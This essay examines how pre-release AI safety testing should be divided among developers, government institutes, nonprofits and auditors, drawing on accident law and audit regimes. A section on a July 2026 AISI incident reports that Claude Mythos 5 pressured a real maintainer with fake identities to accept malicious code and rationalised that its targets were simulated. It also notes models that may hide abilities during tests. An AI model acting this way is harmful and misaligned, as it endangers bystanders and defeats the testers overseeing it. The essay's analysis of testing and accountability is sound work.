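# Who should carry out safety tests on AI models before release: developers, independent bodies or both

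## Safety tests before release and the parties who run them

A safety test before release is meant to find out whether an AI model has dangerous abilities or behaves dangerously. A tester might check whether a model can break into a computer network, help a novice make a chemical weapon, or deceive the people who supervise it. The developer, the company that trains the model, usually runs these tests. Outsiders now run them too, including government institutes, nonprofit research groups and commercial firms.

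Nobody has settled how to divide safety testing between AI developers and independent bodies. In the American car industry, a federal agency crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) contrasts that with AI, where the government has largely trusted companies to police themselves. Understanding what a test involves makes it easier to judge whether AI should move closer to the car industry's practice.

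### What a test involves

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated cyberattack called The Last Ones. Anthropic, which developed the model, had announced it on 7 April.

Testers start by choosing a particular harm and a route to it, because "Is this model dangerous?" is too vague to test. Here the harm is the theft of a company's data, and the route is a model that breaks into the company's network by itself after someone tells it to. This choice limits what the result can mean. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* states that the testers explicitly directed the model to attack and gave it network access. The test measured whether the model could carry out an attack. Whether it would attack without instructions is a question about behaviour and needs a different test.

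Next the tester builds a task that simulates the threat, since nobody can test a model's attacks on a real firm. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes The Last Ones as a simulated corporate network of many machines, where the target is a protected internal database. To reach it, the model has to scout the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords, move between machines and figure out how unfamiliar programs work. The attack has 32 steps grouped into 9 milestones, so a run that fails halfway still earns a score. A human expert would need about 20 hours, according to TokenFeed's *An AI just passed every cyberattack test Britain could design*. AISI also sets "capture the flag" exercises, which Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos Moment* describes as controlled hacking puzzles that each isolate a single skill. Such tasks become less useful as models improve, so AISI,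 which began in 2023 with questions in a chat window, has had to keep building harder tests.

The next step is elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's full abilities so that the test does not underrate them. A model that can only type answers into a chat box cannot break into a computer system, so in the runs that *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* analyses, the testers placed each model inside a program that let it act, read the outcome and act again. They also supplied a standard set of hacking tools and allowed budgets of up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Safeguards can also hide a model's abilities, since a model that refuses to attack may still be able to. Weak elicitation is hard to spot afterwards because a low score looks much the same whether the model lacked the ability or the tester gave it too little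 time and too few tools.

Testers need to run a test several times because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones. The model took over the entire network in three of them and was the first to finish the simulation, as The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with about 16 for an earlier Claude model, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?*.

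Somebody then has to interpret those numbers. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. TokenFeed reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later succeeded six times out of ten, but on those counts alone the improvement could be luck. The exact rate may not matter much for this threat, since an attacker who fails can often try again. It matters more that, as The Decoder notes, the simulated network had no security monitoring and no one defending it. The result is therefore good evidence that the model could take over a weakly defended network when instructed to, but much weaker evidence that it could do the same to a well-guarded bank.

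The last step is deciding whether to release the model. Test scores alone cannot settle this, because someone must judge how much risk is tolerable and what safeguards would reduce it. The party that decides can be different from the one that runs the tests. In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because it considered the model too great a threat to cybersecurity (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). By June the company had Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible form of a successor, Claude Mythos 5. AISI had measured the original model's abilities, but Anthropic made the decision to withhold it.

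### Who the testers are

Developers' own teams have access to a model first and know the most about its training. Their tests usually follow a written company policy, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All other testers, including rival developers, count as outside testers.

Britain and the United States each have a dedicated government institute. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department and tests models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, it began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up in 2023 and the Trump administration renamed in 2025. In autumn 2026 it was renamed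 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the older name is still more familiar.

CAISI is less secure than its place in a large department suggests. According to Tom's Hardware, it still had no permanent legal standing in May, and one director had lost the post after four days. According to the Associated Press, the next director had resigned by November and the centre had only an acting head. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the news agency that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this will influence the centre's findings, while others think it could bring more prominence and money.

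A third group began as nonprofit research organisations. METR measures how well AI agents (models that use software tools and work through long tasks with little supervision) can operate on their own. Apollo Research looks for signs that a model deceives its developer or its users, and Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly promoted work by outside evaluators, but the Associated Press points out that the companies can limit these testers' access or do without them.

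Commercial firms also take part. Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, worked with CAISI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 models on it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models often answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous. The company kept the questions private because a model trained on them could score well without the underlying skill. Commercial auditors may run no tests of their own and instead check whether a developer's tests and controls match the developer's description of them.

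### The American position in 2026

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before public release. OpenAI and Anthropic had already renegotiated their 2024 agreements, which brought the total to five developers. Meta was not among them. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

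The count shows that the centre was busy, but it is weak evidence of how thorough the tests were, because the announcement included no list of models or findings. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reports that the announcement's web page disappeared within a week and that the link later led to CAISI's general site. According to Hsiao's (2026) *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, the administration told the centre in June to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models.

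On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under Section 3, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, is responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their cyber abilities. Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days. The section states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

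The 30 days end when the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, which can happen well before public release. The threshold concerns only cyber abilities, so a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the scheme, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

The length of the window was a compromise. An abandoned draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review could still miss risks if the window is too short, the criteria are too narrow, or major developers decline to take part. The order also provided no new funding.

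The administration finished the details of the voluntary tests by early August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, according to Rozen (2026) in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House decided to show the framework only to participating companies. The framework was expected to set the rules for government access, including confidentiality and trade secret protection. In mid-October it was still unpublished, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, and outsiders could not tell which models it covered. A public hacking benchmark would help attackers and let developers train for the test, but secrecy also stops outsiders from catching mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards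 Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects in particular that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it.

Commentators dispute how voluntary the scheme is. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, an advocacy group hostile to the administration, argues that it is voluntary in name only. On 12 June the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them out of public use. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group and said that the government had asked it to; the administration cleared a wider launch in July. None of this happened under the terms of the order, and export controls are a separate power, but a developer deciding whether to volunteer would be unwise to ignore these events.

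The newest step adds private auditors. In the autumn leading companies signed an accord with the White House, agreeing to work with "independent auditors", as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports. On 3 December the signatories agreed that by the end of the month they would form internal teams and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and that by 31 January 2027 they would have minimum standards for internal controls. None of the milestones in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) requires companies to wait for an auditor's verdict before releasing a model. A bill from November would go further and require an NSA review before deployment, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

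### Why "before release"?

All these schemes focus on release, whether to the public or to selected partners. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that this focus suits ordinary products better than AI, because a powerful model can do harm while it is still inside the company. Thieves may steal it, employees may secretly misuse it, or the model, working as an agent on the company's research, may pursue unintended goals and sabotage the work or copy itself elsewhere. A test just before release comes too late to prevent these harms if staff have been using the model for months. METR therefore wants developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and to pair the tests with better security, monitoring and disclosure.

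Later events have mostly strengthened the argument. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic used unreleased models to find weaknesses in encryption. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI* reports that they alerted the government, restricted access to the findings even among their own staff and tightened security around their most capable models. The companies cite the episode as a reason to test before release, since defenders learned of the flaws early. It also supports METR's point, because the dangerous ability existed inside the two companies before any customer could use it. Federal agencies have begun to treat the period before release as hazardous in itself. In October NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST,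 NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* summarises. The practices cover agents that act without instructions and get around their operators' controls.

There is still a case for keeping release as a checkpoint. Release puts the model in the hands of far more people, and a developer that publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot take them back. Release is also a visible event that a rule can refer to, and by then the model has nearly stopped changing, so test results roughly describe what users will get. METR accepts that testing at this point is probably necessary but objects to relying on it alone. It is sensible to treat "before release" as a deadline, with some tests due much earlier. Early tests make the choice of tester harder, because outsiders need access while the developer is still working on the model if they are to test it before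 staff use it widely.

### Three ways to assign the work

Under the first arrangement, a standing body tests models from different developers or oversees their testing. This body is a permanent organisation that belongs to no single developer.

Under least-cost assignment, each test goes to the party that can run it at the lowest total cost, including the expected cost of errors. That party may be the model's developer, a rival or another outsider, and may differ from test to test.

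In a mixed arrangement, developers and outsiders divide the duties. For example, a developer might build and run a test, an outside tester might check the method, and a government agency might decide how to act on the result.

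## The separate duties within responsibility for a test

Under all three arrangements, responsibility for a safety test consists of separate duties, though people often discuss it as one job. These duties include choosing the pass mark, running the test and paying if the result was wrong. Different parties can hold them, and a good argument for giving the developer one duty may not justify giving it the rest.

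### Seven duties and one model

Suppose someone needs to find out whether a developer's new model would help a novice make a biological weapon. One option is an uplift study, which compares how well people do a related but harmless task with and without the model's help. The table splits responsibility for that study into seven duties and assigns each to a different party.

| Duty | What it involves | Who might hold it |
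|---|---|---|
| Set the standard | Decide how much help to novices is too much | A government standards agency |
| Design the test | Choose the tasks, participants and scoring | A biosecurity nonprofit |
| Run the test | Recruit people, give them the model, record what they do | A university laboratory |
| Pay | Cover staff, participants and computing | A charitable foundation |
| Check the result | Repeat the test or search the records for mistakes | A commercial auditor |
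| Decide on release | Weigh the result with other evidence, then allow, restrict or delay release | A regulator |
| Answer for harm | Explain what went wrong and, if necessary, compensate victims | The developer |

Nobody is likely to choose this exact arrangement, since seven organisations would have to share confidential information and agree on a timetable. But it shows that one duty can be reassigned without reassigning the others. For instance, the regulator could hand the release decision back to the developer without changing the study.

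Some duties are easier to separate than others. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, notes that interpreting a result accurately can require extensive knowledge of how the test was built. If a nonprofit builds a test, an auditor who never speaks to it might therefore misread the scores. Paying for a test is easier to separate from the other duties. Developers stand to gain the most from advanced models, so there is a case for having them pay most of the cost, but the memo warns that letting them do the work as well creates a conflict of interest.

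"Answering for harm" can mean several things. In *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues distinguish the obligations that come with a role, causal contribution to an outcome, legal liability, and moral responsibility. They understand moral responsibility as answerability, meaning that it is fair to ask the party for its reasons, and if the reasons are good it may deserve no blame. They write about driverless cars and medical software and exclude general-purpose models, but the distinctions apply to those models too. If the university laboratory mislabels its data and a dangerous model passes and causes harm, the laboratory has failed in its role and helped to cause the harm, but a contract may still leave the developer legally liable.

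Dividing the duties among seven parties also worsens what Ryan and colleagues call the "problem of many hands", unless someone writes down in advance who holds which duty. They explain that when many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible, and some escape blame while others take too much.

### Grounds for giving someone a duty

In *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001), the philosopher David Miller asks how to decide who must put a bad situation right when many people could help. He discusses four grounds for assigning someone this responsibility: causing the situation, being morally to blame for it, being the most capable of fixing it, and belonging to the same community as the people who suffer.

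Miller is mainly concerned with people who are already in trouble, whereas a safety test should come before any harm. The grounds still apply if we count it as a bad situation that a powerful model exists and nobody knows whether it is dangerous.

The developer created the uncertainty about the model's safety by deciding to build it, which is a reason to hold the developer responsible for testing. This is a better reason for making the developer pay for the test than for letting it run the test, because causing a risk does not make a developer good at measuring it.

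Blame requires wrongdoing. A developer that hid an alarming result would be to blame for the public's ignorance and might fairly lose the chance to test its next model alone. But training a model carefully and lawfully is not obviously wrong, so in the ordinary case blame may not make anyone responsible for testing.

If tests are assigned by capacity, different tests will go to different parties. The developer usually knows the model best, while a government weapons laboratory knows more about pathogens. Miller points out that capacity includes both how effective a party would be and how much of a burden the work would be for it, and the most effective party may not be the one with the lightest burden. Assigning tests by capacity is also open to the objection that it is unfair, since the most capable party could end up with the work every time.

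Community helps to explain why a government would pay for tests of models that it did not build. A state has special obligations to protect its own citizens, whether or not it did anything to endanger them. But models cross borders, so a British test may protect people in Kenya too, and we cannot infer from the British government's duty to its own citizens whether Kenyans are entitled to see the result.

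These grounds conflict when, say, a small company employs no biologists and plans to publish the weights of a model with strong biology skills. Causation points to the company, capacity to a government laboratory or a larger rival, and community to the government of every country where people will download the model. Miller holds that any of these connections can ground a duty, and that where several parties have one, we have to weigh how strong each connection is rather than apply a fixed ranking.

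The separate duties within a test can be assigned on different grounds. A company could pay for the test because it caused the risk, a laboratory could run it because it has the skills, and a government could decide on release because it owes protection to the people at risk. The hardest disputes will be about who runs the test, because the company that caused the risk is often also the best able to measure it, and it has the most to gain from a reassuring result.

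### Matching the tester to the test

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) takes a more empirical approach, comparing how nine auditing regimes in other industries divide the work. Eight are American and cover aircraft certification, radio devices, company accounts, securities products, medical software, and cybersecurity for nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. The ninth is the European Union's regime for large online platforms.

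An audit can be split into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In the regimes compared this way, public bodies tended to do more where the risks were severe or poorly understood, where safety claims were expensive to verify, where the information was sensitive, and where a few companies dominated the market. In nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies judge the evidence themselves. Private parties do most of the work for radio devices, which are less potentially harmful and too numerous and varied for an agency to examine each one.

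Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into a method with three steps:

1. Ask whether the audit is critical, which depends on the severity and uncertainty of the risk, the cost of verification and the sensitivity of the information. If it is, a public body or an auditor appointed by one should do it.
2. Ask who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently, given how many audits there will be.
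3. Choose the kind of auditor that fits both answers.

For AI, they conclude that public bodies should take a direct part in tests for critical risks when those tests need deep access to the model, including its internal workings. Private auditors under public oversight could review a company's governance and security, and run tests that only send the model questions and score its answers. A jurisdiction as large as the United States might need hundreds of public employees for this.

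The method depends heavily on the assumption that a regime works when the auditor's characteristics suit the risk. Stein and colleagues did not measure whether any of the nine regimes is effective, and they acknowledge that politics and history also shaped them. An industry with a badly designed regime would therefore still count as a precedent. They also expect strong public concern to let governments build expertise, but this has not gone well in the United States. CAISI's entire $10 million budget would pay about 80 people at the $122,000 salary the paper gives for a nuclear cybersecurity analyst, with nothing left for computing.

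Thurnherr and colleagues adapt this framework to the duty of designing tests. Their memo announces nine criteria, though its numbered headings come to eight. Four concern the risk:

- the subject expertise that the test requires;
- whether designing it involves classified information;
- how urgently anyone needs it;
- how strong the designer's incentives are to prevent the harm.

The other four concern the method:

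- how much access to the model the designer needs;
- what the design work costs;
- the technical skill involved;
- how easily a public body could verify that the finished test works.

The memo first considers who is capable of designing the test, then which of them is suitable based on speed, independence and verifiability. Verifiability matters because a conflict of interest does less damage if outsiders can spot a bad test. Designing a test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons may require classified information and extensive access, so the memo recommends that government institutes build it in-house. For the uplift study in the table, where the information is public, it recommends that public bodies fund several outside groups and perhaps also require developers to produce tests that others can verify. It recommends the same for tests of cyber misuse that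 need no special access.

These recommendations assume that a government can judge tests built by others and will have money to fund them. The memo also doesn't weight its criteria. When a threat is urgent, the need for speed may favour testing by the developer while the developer's incentives count against it, and the memo leaves that choice to judgement. The memo's broad agreement with Stein and colleagues is not independent support, since the two works share three authors.

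### Who has to prove what

Even a sensible division of duties leaves open whether to release a model when test results are unclear. The model is released if the tester has to prove that it is dangerous, but held back if the developer has to prove that it is safe.

*Shifting the burden of proof*, an essay written when METR was still called ARC Evals, argues that the developer should have to prove safety. One reason is that the worst outcomes are far worse than a delay, and another is that tests may miss dangerous abilities, especially in a model that hides them. The essay also expects developers to have more money, expertise and access than outside testers, and so to be better placed to produce the evidence. It compares them to drug companies, which must run trials and submit the results to the US Food and Drug Administration before they can sell a drug. The rule therefore allows a mixed arrangement,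 in which the developer supplies the evidence and a public body reviews it.

Showing that a model is safe takes far more evidence than showing that it is dangerous. One successful attack shows that a model can attack, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't. If a tester sees no dangerous behaviour in 3,000 independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000 at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a million conversations a day would include about 1,000 dangerous ones. This estimate also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the model does not behave better when it recognises a test.

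A simple calculation helps show whether the default should be release or delay. Let *p* be the probability, after testing, that the model is dangerous. Let *H* be the harm from releasing a dangerous model and *D* the loss from delaying a safe one. Release has the lower expected loss when *pH* < (1 − *p*)*D*, or equivalently when *p* < *D*/(*D* + *H*). If *H* is 99 times *D*, release should wait unless the probability of danger is below 1%. A rule that allows release until a tester shows that danger is more likely than not sets the threshold at 50%, which is right only if *H* and *D* are equal.

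How far this supports the essay depends on how severe the possible harms are. Those in the essay include the destruction of humanity, which pushes the threshold close to zero. If the worst realistic misuse of a model were mass spam, the same formula would give a much higher threshold.

The burden of proof also determines who bears the consequences of uncertainty. If the tester must prove that a model is dangerous, the public carries the risk of whatever the tests missed. If the developer must prove that the model is safe, it loses revenue and its customers wait, even if the model is harmless. The burden also affects how the developer approaches testing. A developer that can release its model unless someone proves danger has little reason to pay for thorough elicitation or to give outsiders good access. One that must prove safety has a reason to do both, but it also has a reason to make weak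 evidence look strong, so someone else would still need to check the result.

The most serious difficulty is that, as the essay acknowledges, nobody at the time knew how to prove a model safe. Taken literally, the rule could have stopped all new releases. Safety engineers usually accept less than proof. Ryan and colleagues describe the safety case, in which a manufacturer or operator breaks the claim that a system is acceptably safe into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. A regulator or independent assessor then reviews the case. The remaining risk has to be tolerable and as low as the manufacturer can reasonably make it. This burden is more workable, but it gives a lot of power to whoever decides what "tolerable" means.

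### When one official sets the standard and applies it

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director both writes the standard and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists argues that this weakens the scheme's credibility, because no outside party with technical expertise can catch mistakes. If the benchmark misses an important kind of cyberattack, the office that overlooked it will also interpret the results. The director could also adjust the standard to suit a particular model, and secrecy would make this hard to notice.

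Combining the roles is sometimes reasonable. In the nuclear case that Stein and colleagues examined, public bodies help to develop the audits and also judge the evidence. People who built a test understand its scores, and using one office saves time when the government has a model for only 30 days. The stakes of this particular decision are also limited, at least formally, because the scheme is voluntary.

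The Federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation accepts that the extra step would take time and money but considers this manageable because the centres already have secure facilities, technical staff and defence contracts. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for funding.

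This would deal with pressure from developers better than with pressure from the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, and the proposed assessors rely on that department's contracts. A centre that told the director the benchmark was poor would be criticising part of the department that funds it. A second opinion from such a centre would still be better than none, particularly if the centre could report disagreements to Congress or an agency outside the department.

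### Who answers for the July 2026 incident?

In July 2026 AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in all, to compare the networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

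Much of the case against AISI as the tester comes from its own account. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It had no monitoring designed to follow the runs in real time, and in some runs a faulty prompt told the agent, in effect, that the task had no permitted solution. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It also had a warning four days before the first unsanctioned action in its own tests. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation.

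The case against the developer rests on how differently the models behaved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. By AISI's figures, they also occurred in one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and in none of the 44 runs with the other five models. The test conditions alone do not explain that gap, though weaker models may have lacked the skill to try. Anthropic also replayed the test from partway through one run. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The 83% figure does not show how often Mythos 5 attacks in general, because the run had already gone wrong by the point where the replays started.

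AISI's researchers found further evidence against the model in simulated versions of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. It also often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers saw similar results in other companies' models.

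Both parties contributed to the incident, so causation does not settle who should answer for it. The model could not have reached the maintainer without internet access, and a better-behaved model would probably have done no harm with that access. Each party's capacity to prevent the harm is a more useful guide. AISI controlled the connection and could have watched the runs, while Anthropic is the party that can change how the model behaves. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports Anthropic's statement that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. But AISI's security team caught it in this test, so the statement is better evidence about Anthropic's own operations than about who should have contained these runs.

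It is reasonable, then, for AISI to answer for containment and Anthropic for the model's conduct. AISI (2026) took a similar position in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. It wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, and it treated the model's failure as an additional cause. To protect bystanders, containment has to come first. A tester looking for dangerous abilities should plan for the possibility that the model will use them.

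Lemieux and Abouzeid reach a compatible view by borrowing three roles from criminology: a handler restrains the potential offender, a guardian protects the target, and a place manager controls the setting. They argue that at AISI the handler was weak by design, but the human guardians did their job. One of them was the maintainer, who had never agreed to take part in a safety test. They treat the question of who could have prevented the incident as separate from blame or legal liability.

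If the maintainer had accepted the code, someone might have had to compensate the project's users. Making the tester pay all of the compensation could turn outside testers into what Ryan and colleagues call a liability sink, a party that takes the blame for a system it did not create. Small nonprofits might then stop testing. If the developer had to pay it all, testers would have less reason to be careful, and developers would have a good reason to refuse when testers ask them to switch off safeguards. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public institutes could take on liability for outside groups in the short term. That would help a nonprofit, but when the tester is itself a public institute, as it was here, taxpayers would pay.

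Related incidents show why neither party should have the final say on the cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Lemieux and Abouzeid recount that in July Anthropic described the incidents known at the time as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief. To its credit, Anthropic published the correction itself, but it had at first attributed more of the fault to the test set-up and less to its product. After the July incident at AISI, the institute said it intended to work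 on an independent review with METR, which had neither trained the models nor run the test.

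## Giving each test to the party that can do it at least cost

Least-cost assignment comes from accident law, where scholars have argued since the 1960s about who should pay when several parties could have prevented the same harm.

### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the sum of the cost of accidents and the cost of preventing them. One way is to place the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the accident most cheaply. Suppose a machine causes injuries that cost $10,000 a year. The manufacturer could prevent them with a guard costing $1,000 a year, and the employer with $4,000 of extra training. If the manufacturer has to pay for injuries, it will fit the guard, but if the employer has to pay, it may buy the training, which wastes $3,000.

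When courts decide whether someone was negligent, they usually ask only whether that party should have taken a precaution, while Calabresi wanted to know which of several parties should take it. Grush, in *The Inefficiency of the No-Duty-to-Rescue Rule and a Proposed "Similar Risk" Alternative*, describes the American judge Learned Hand's formula for answering the courts' question, which compares the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Both approaches give more weight to cost than to common practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recalls a 1932 case in which the owner of a tugboat without a working radio receiver breached the duty of care, even though going without one was common, because a radio was cheap compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a developer could not excuse a missing safety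 test by pointing out that its competitors skip it too.

Identifying the cheapest cost avoider takes a lot of information. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed the easier question of which party is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. The court then doesn't need to know what a safety guard costs. It makes the manufacturer pay for injuries, and the manufacturer decides whether the guard is worth fitting.

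For AI, this version usually points to the developer, which can retrain the model, add safeguards or delay the release. A rival may run a better test but can't change the model afterwards. But Calabresi and Hirschoff's question is only about who should decide how much testing to buy. The developer could decide that and hire someone else to do the testing.

Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) explains when such a deal will happen. If parties can bargain at no cost, the work will go to whoever can do it most cheaply, no matter whom the law first assigns it to. Suppose the law requires a developer to run a biology test that would cost it $3 million, and a rival with its own laboratory could run an equally good one for $2 million. The developer can pay the rival $2.5 million, and each gains $500,000. But if lawyers and security for the deal cost more than the $1 million saved,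 the developer will run the test itself. The initial assignment therefore matters most where deals are hard to make, as they are between competing AI companies. The people a bad test would endanger also have no say in the deal, so the two companies might agree on a cheap test that doesn't protect those people well enough.

Coase also treated harm as reciprocal, because smoke from a factory hurts the neighbours and stopping the smoke hurts the factory. *The Case for a Duty to Rescue* (Weinrib, 1980) points out that on this view only the final distribution of costs matters, not who caused the danger. The same is true of least-cost assignment, which could give a test to a company that had no part in building the model, simply because that company is good at testing. Causation, one of Miller's grounds for responsibility, would then count only if the model's developer paid for the test.

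### Own-model testing and specialist testing

People who want to give each AI test to the party that can do it at least cost can mean two things. One is own-model testing, in which each developer tests the models it builds. The developer already has the access and the knowledge, and it doesn't have to negotiate a contract or show its secrets to anyone.

Under specialist testing, the developer that is best at one kind of test does it for the whole industry, including its rivals. One company might run everyone's biology tests and another everyone's hacking tests. This saves money when a test is expensive to build and cheap to repeat. If building a test costs 10 and each run costs 1, five developers that each build and run their own spend 55 in total, while one specialist that tests all five models spends 15.

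However, the specialist could achieve most of this saving by giving its rivals copies of the test. So the case for having the specialist also run the test must rest on something a copy can't provide, such as skill in interpreting the results or independence from the company that wants the model to pass.

Specialist testing may also discourage companies from becoming good at testing. Grush discusses a similar argument by William Landes and Richard Posner that if the law makes strong swimmers liable for failing to save people at the beach, some will swim elsewhere. Grush replies that a swimmer will leave only if moving is less of a burden than the rescues they expect to perform. A developer's equivalent of moving would be to close its biology team, which it needs for its own models. If the team is worth 10 a year to the company and testing for others costs 4, the company will keep the team.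 If it must run 20 tests a year at a cost of 2 each, it would do better to close the team. Paying the specialist would remove most of this problem, and would also weaken the complaint that it is unfair to give the most capable company extra work.

### A worked comparison

In this illustrative example, a developer can test its own model for $1 million, but when a hazard is present, it misses it 20% of the time. A rival can do the test for $2 million and misses the hazard 10% of the time, while a standing body can do it for $3 million and misses it 5% of the time. If a miss costs *H* million dollars, the expected total cost for a model with the hazard, in millions of dollars, is 1 + 0.2*H* when the developer tests it, 2 + 0.1*H* when the rival does and 3 + 0.05*H* when the standing body does.

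| Tester | Expected total | *H* = 5 | *H* = 15 | *H* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own developer | 1 + 0.2*H* | 2 | 4 | 21 |
| A rival developer | 2 + 0.1*H* | 2.5 | 3.5 | 12 |
| A standing body | 3 + 0.05*H* | 3.25 | 3.75 | 8 |

The developer and the rival cost the same when 1 + 0.2*H* = 2 + 0.1*H*, which gives *H* = 10. The rival and the standing body cost the same when *H* = 20. So the developer is cheapest when *H* is below 10, the rival between 10 and 20, and the standing body above 20. For a harm as severe as a biological attack, *H* might be in the thousands, and the test's accuracy would matter far more than its price. If only one model in ten has the hazard, the expected cost of a miss falls to a tenth and the switching points rise to 100 and 200.

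The answer depends heavily on miss rates, which nobody knows well. If the rival missed more than 12.5% of hazards instead of 10%, it would not be the cheapest tester at any value of *H*. Unfamiliarity with the model could easily raise its miss rate by that much.

Using two testers may also be cheaper. If the developer and the rival both test the model and their mistakes are independent, together they cost 3 and miss only 2% of hazards (0.2 × 0.1). The standing body also costs 3 but misses 5%, so the pair is better at every value of *H*. But if the developer overlooks everything that the rival overlooks, the pair misses 10%, the same as the rival alone. The pair beats the standing body only if their joint miss rate is below 5%, so it matters a lot whether they use different methods.

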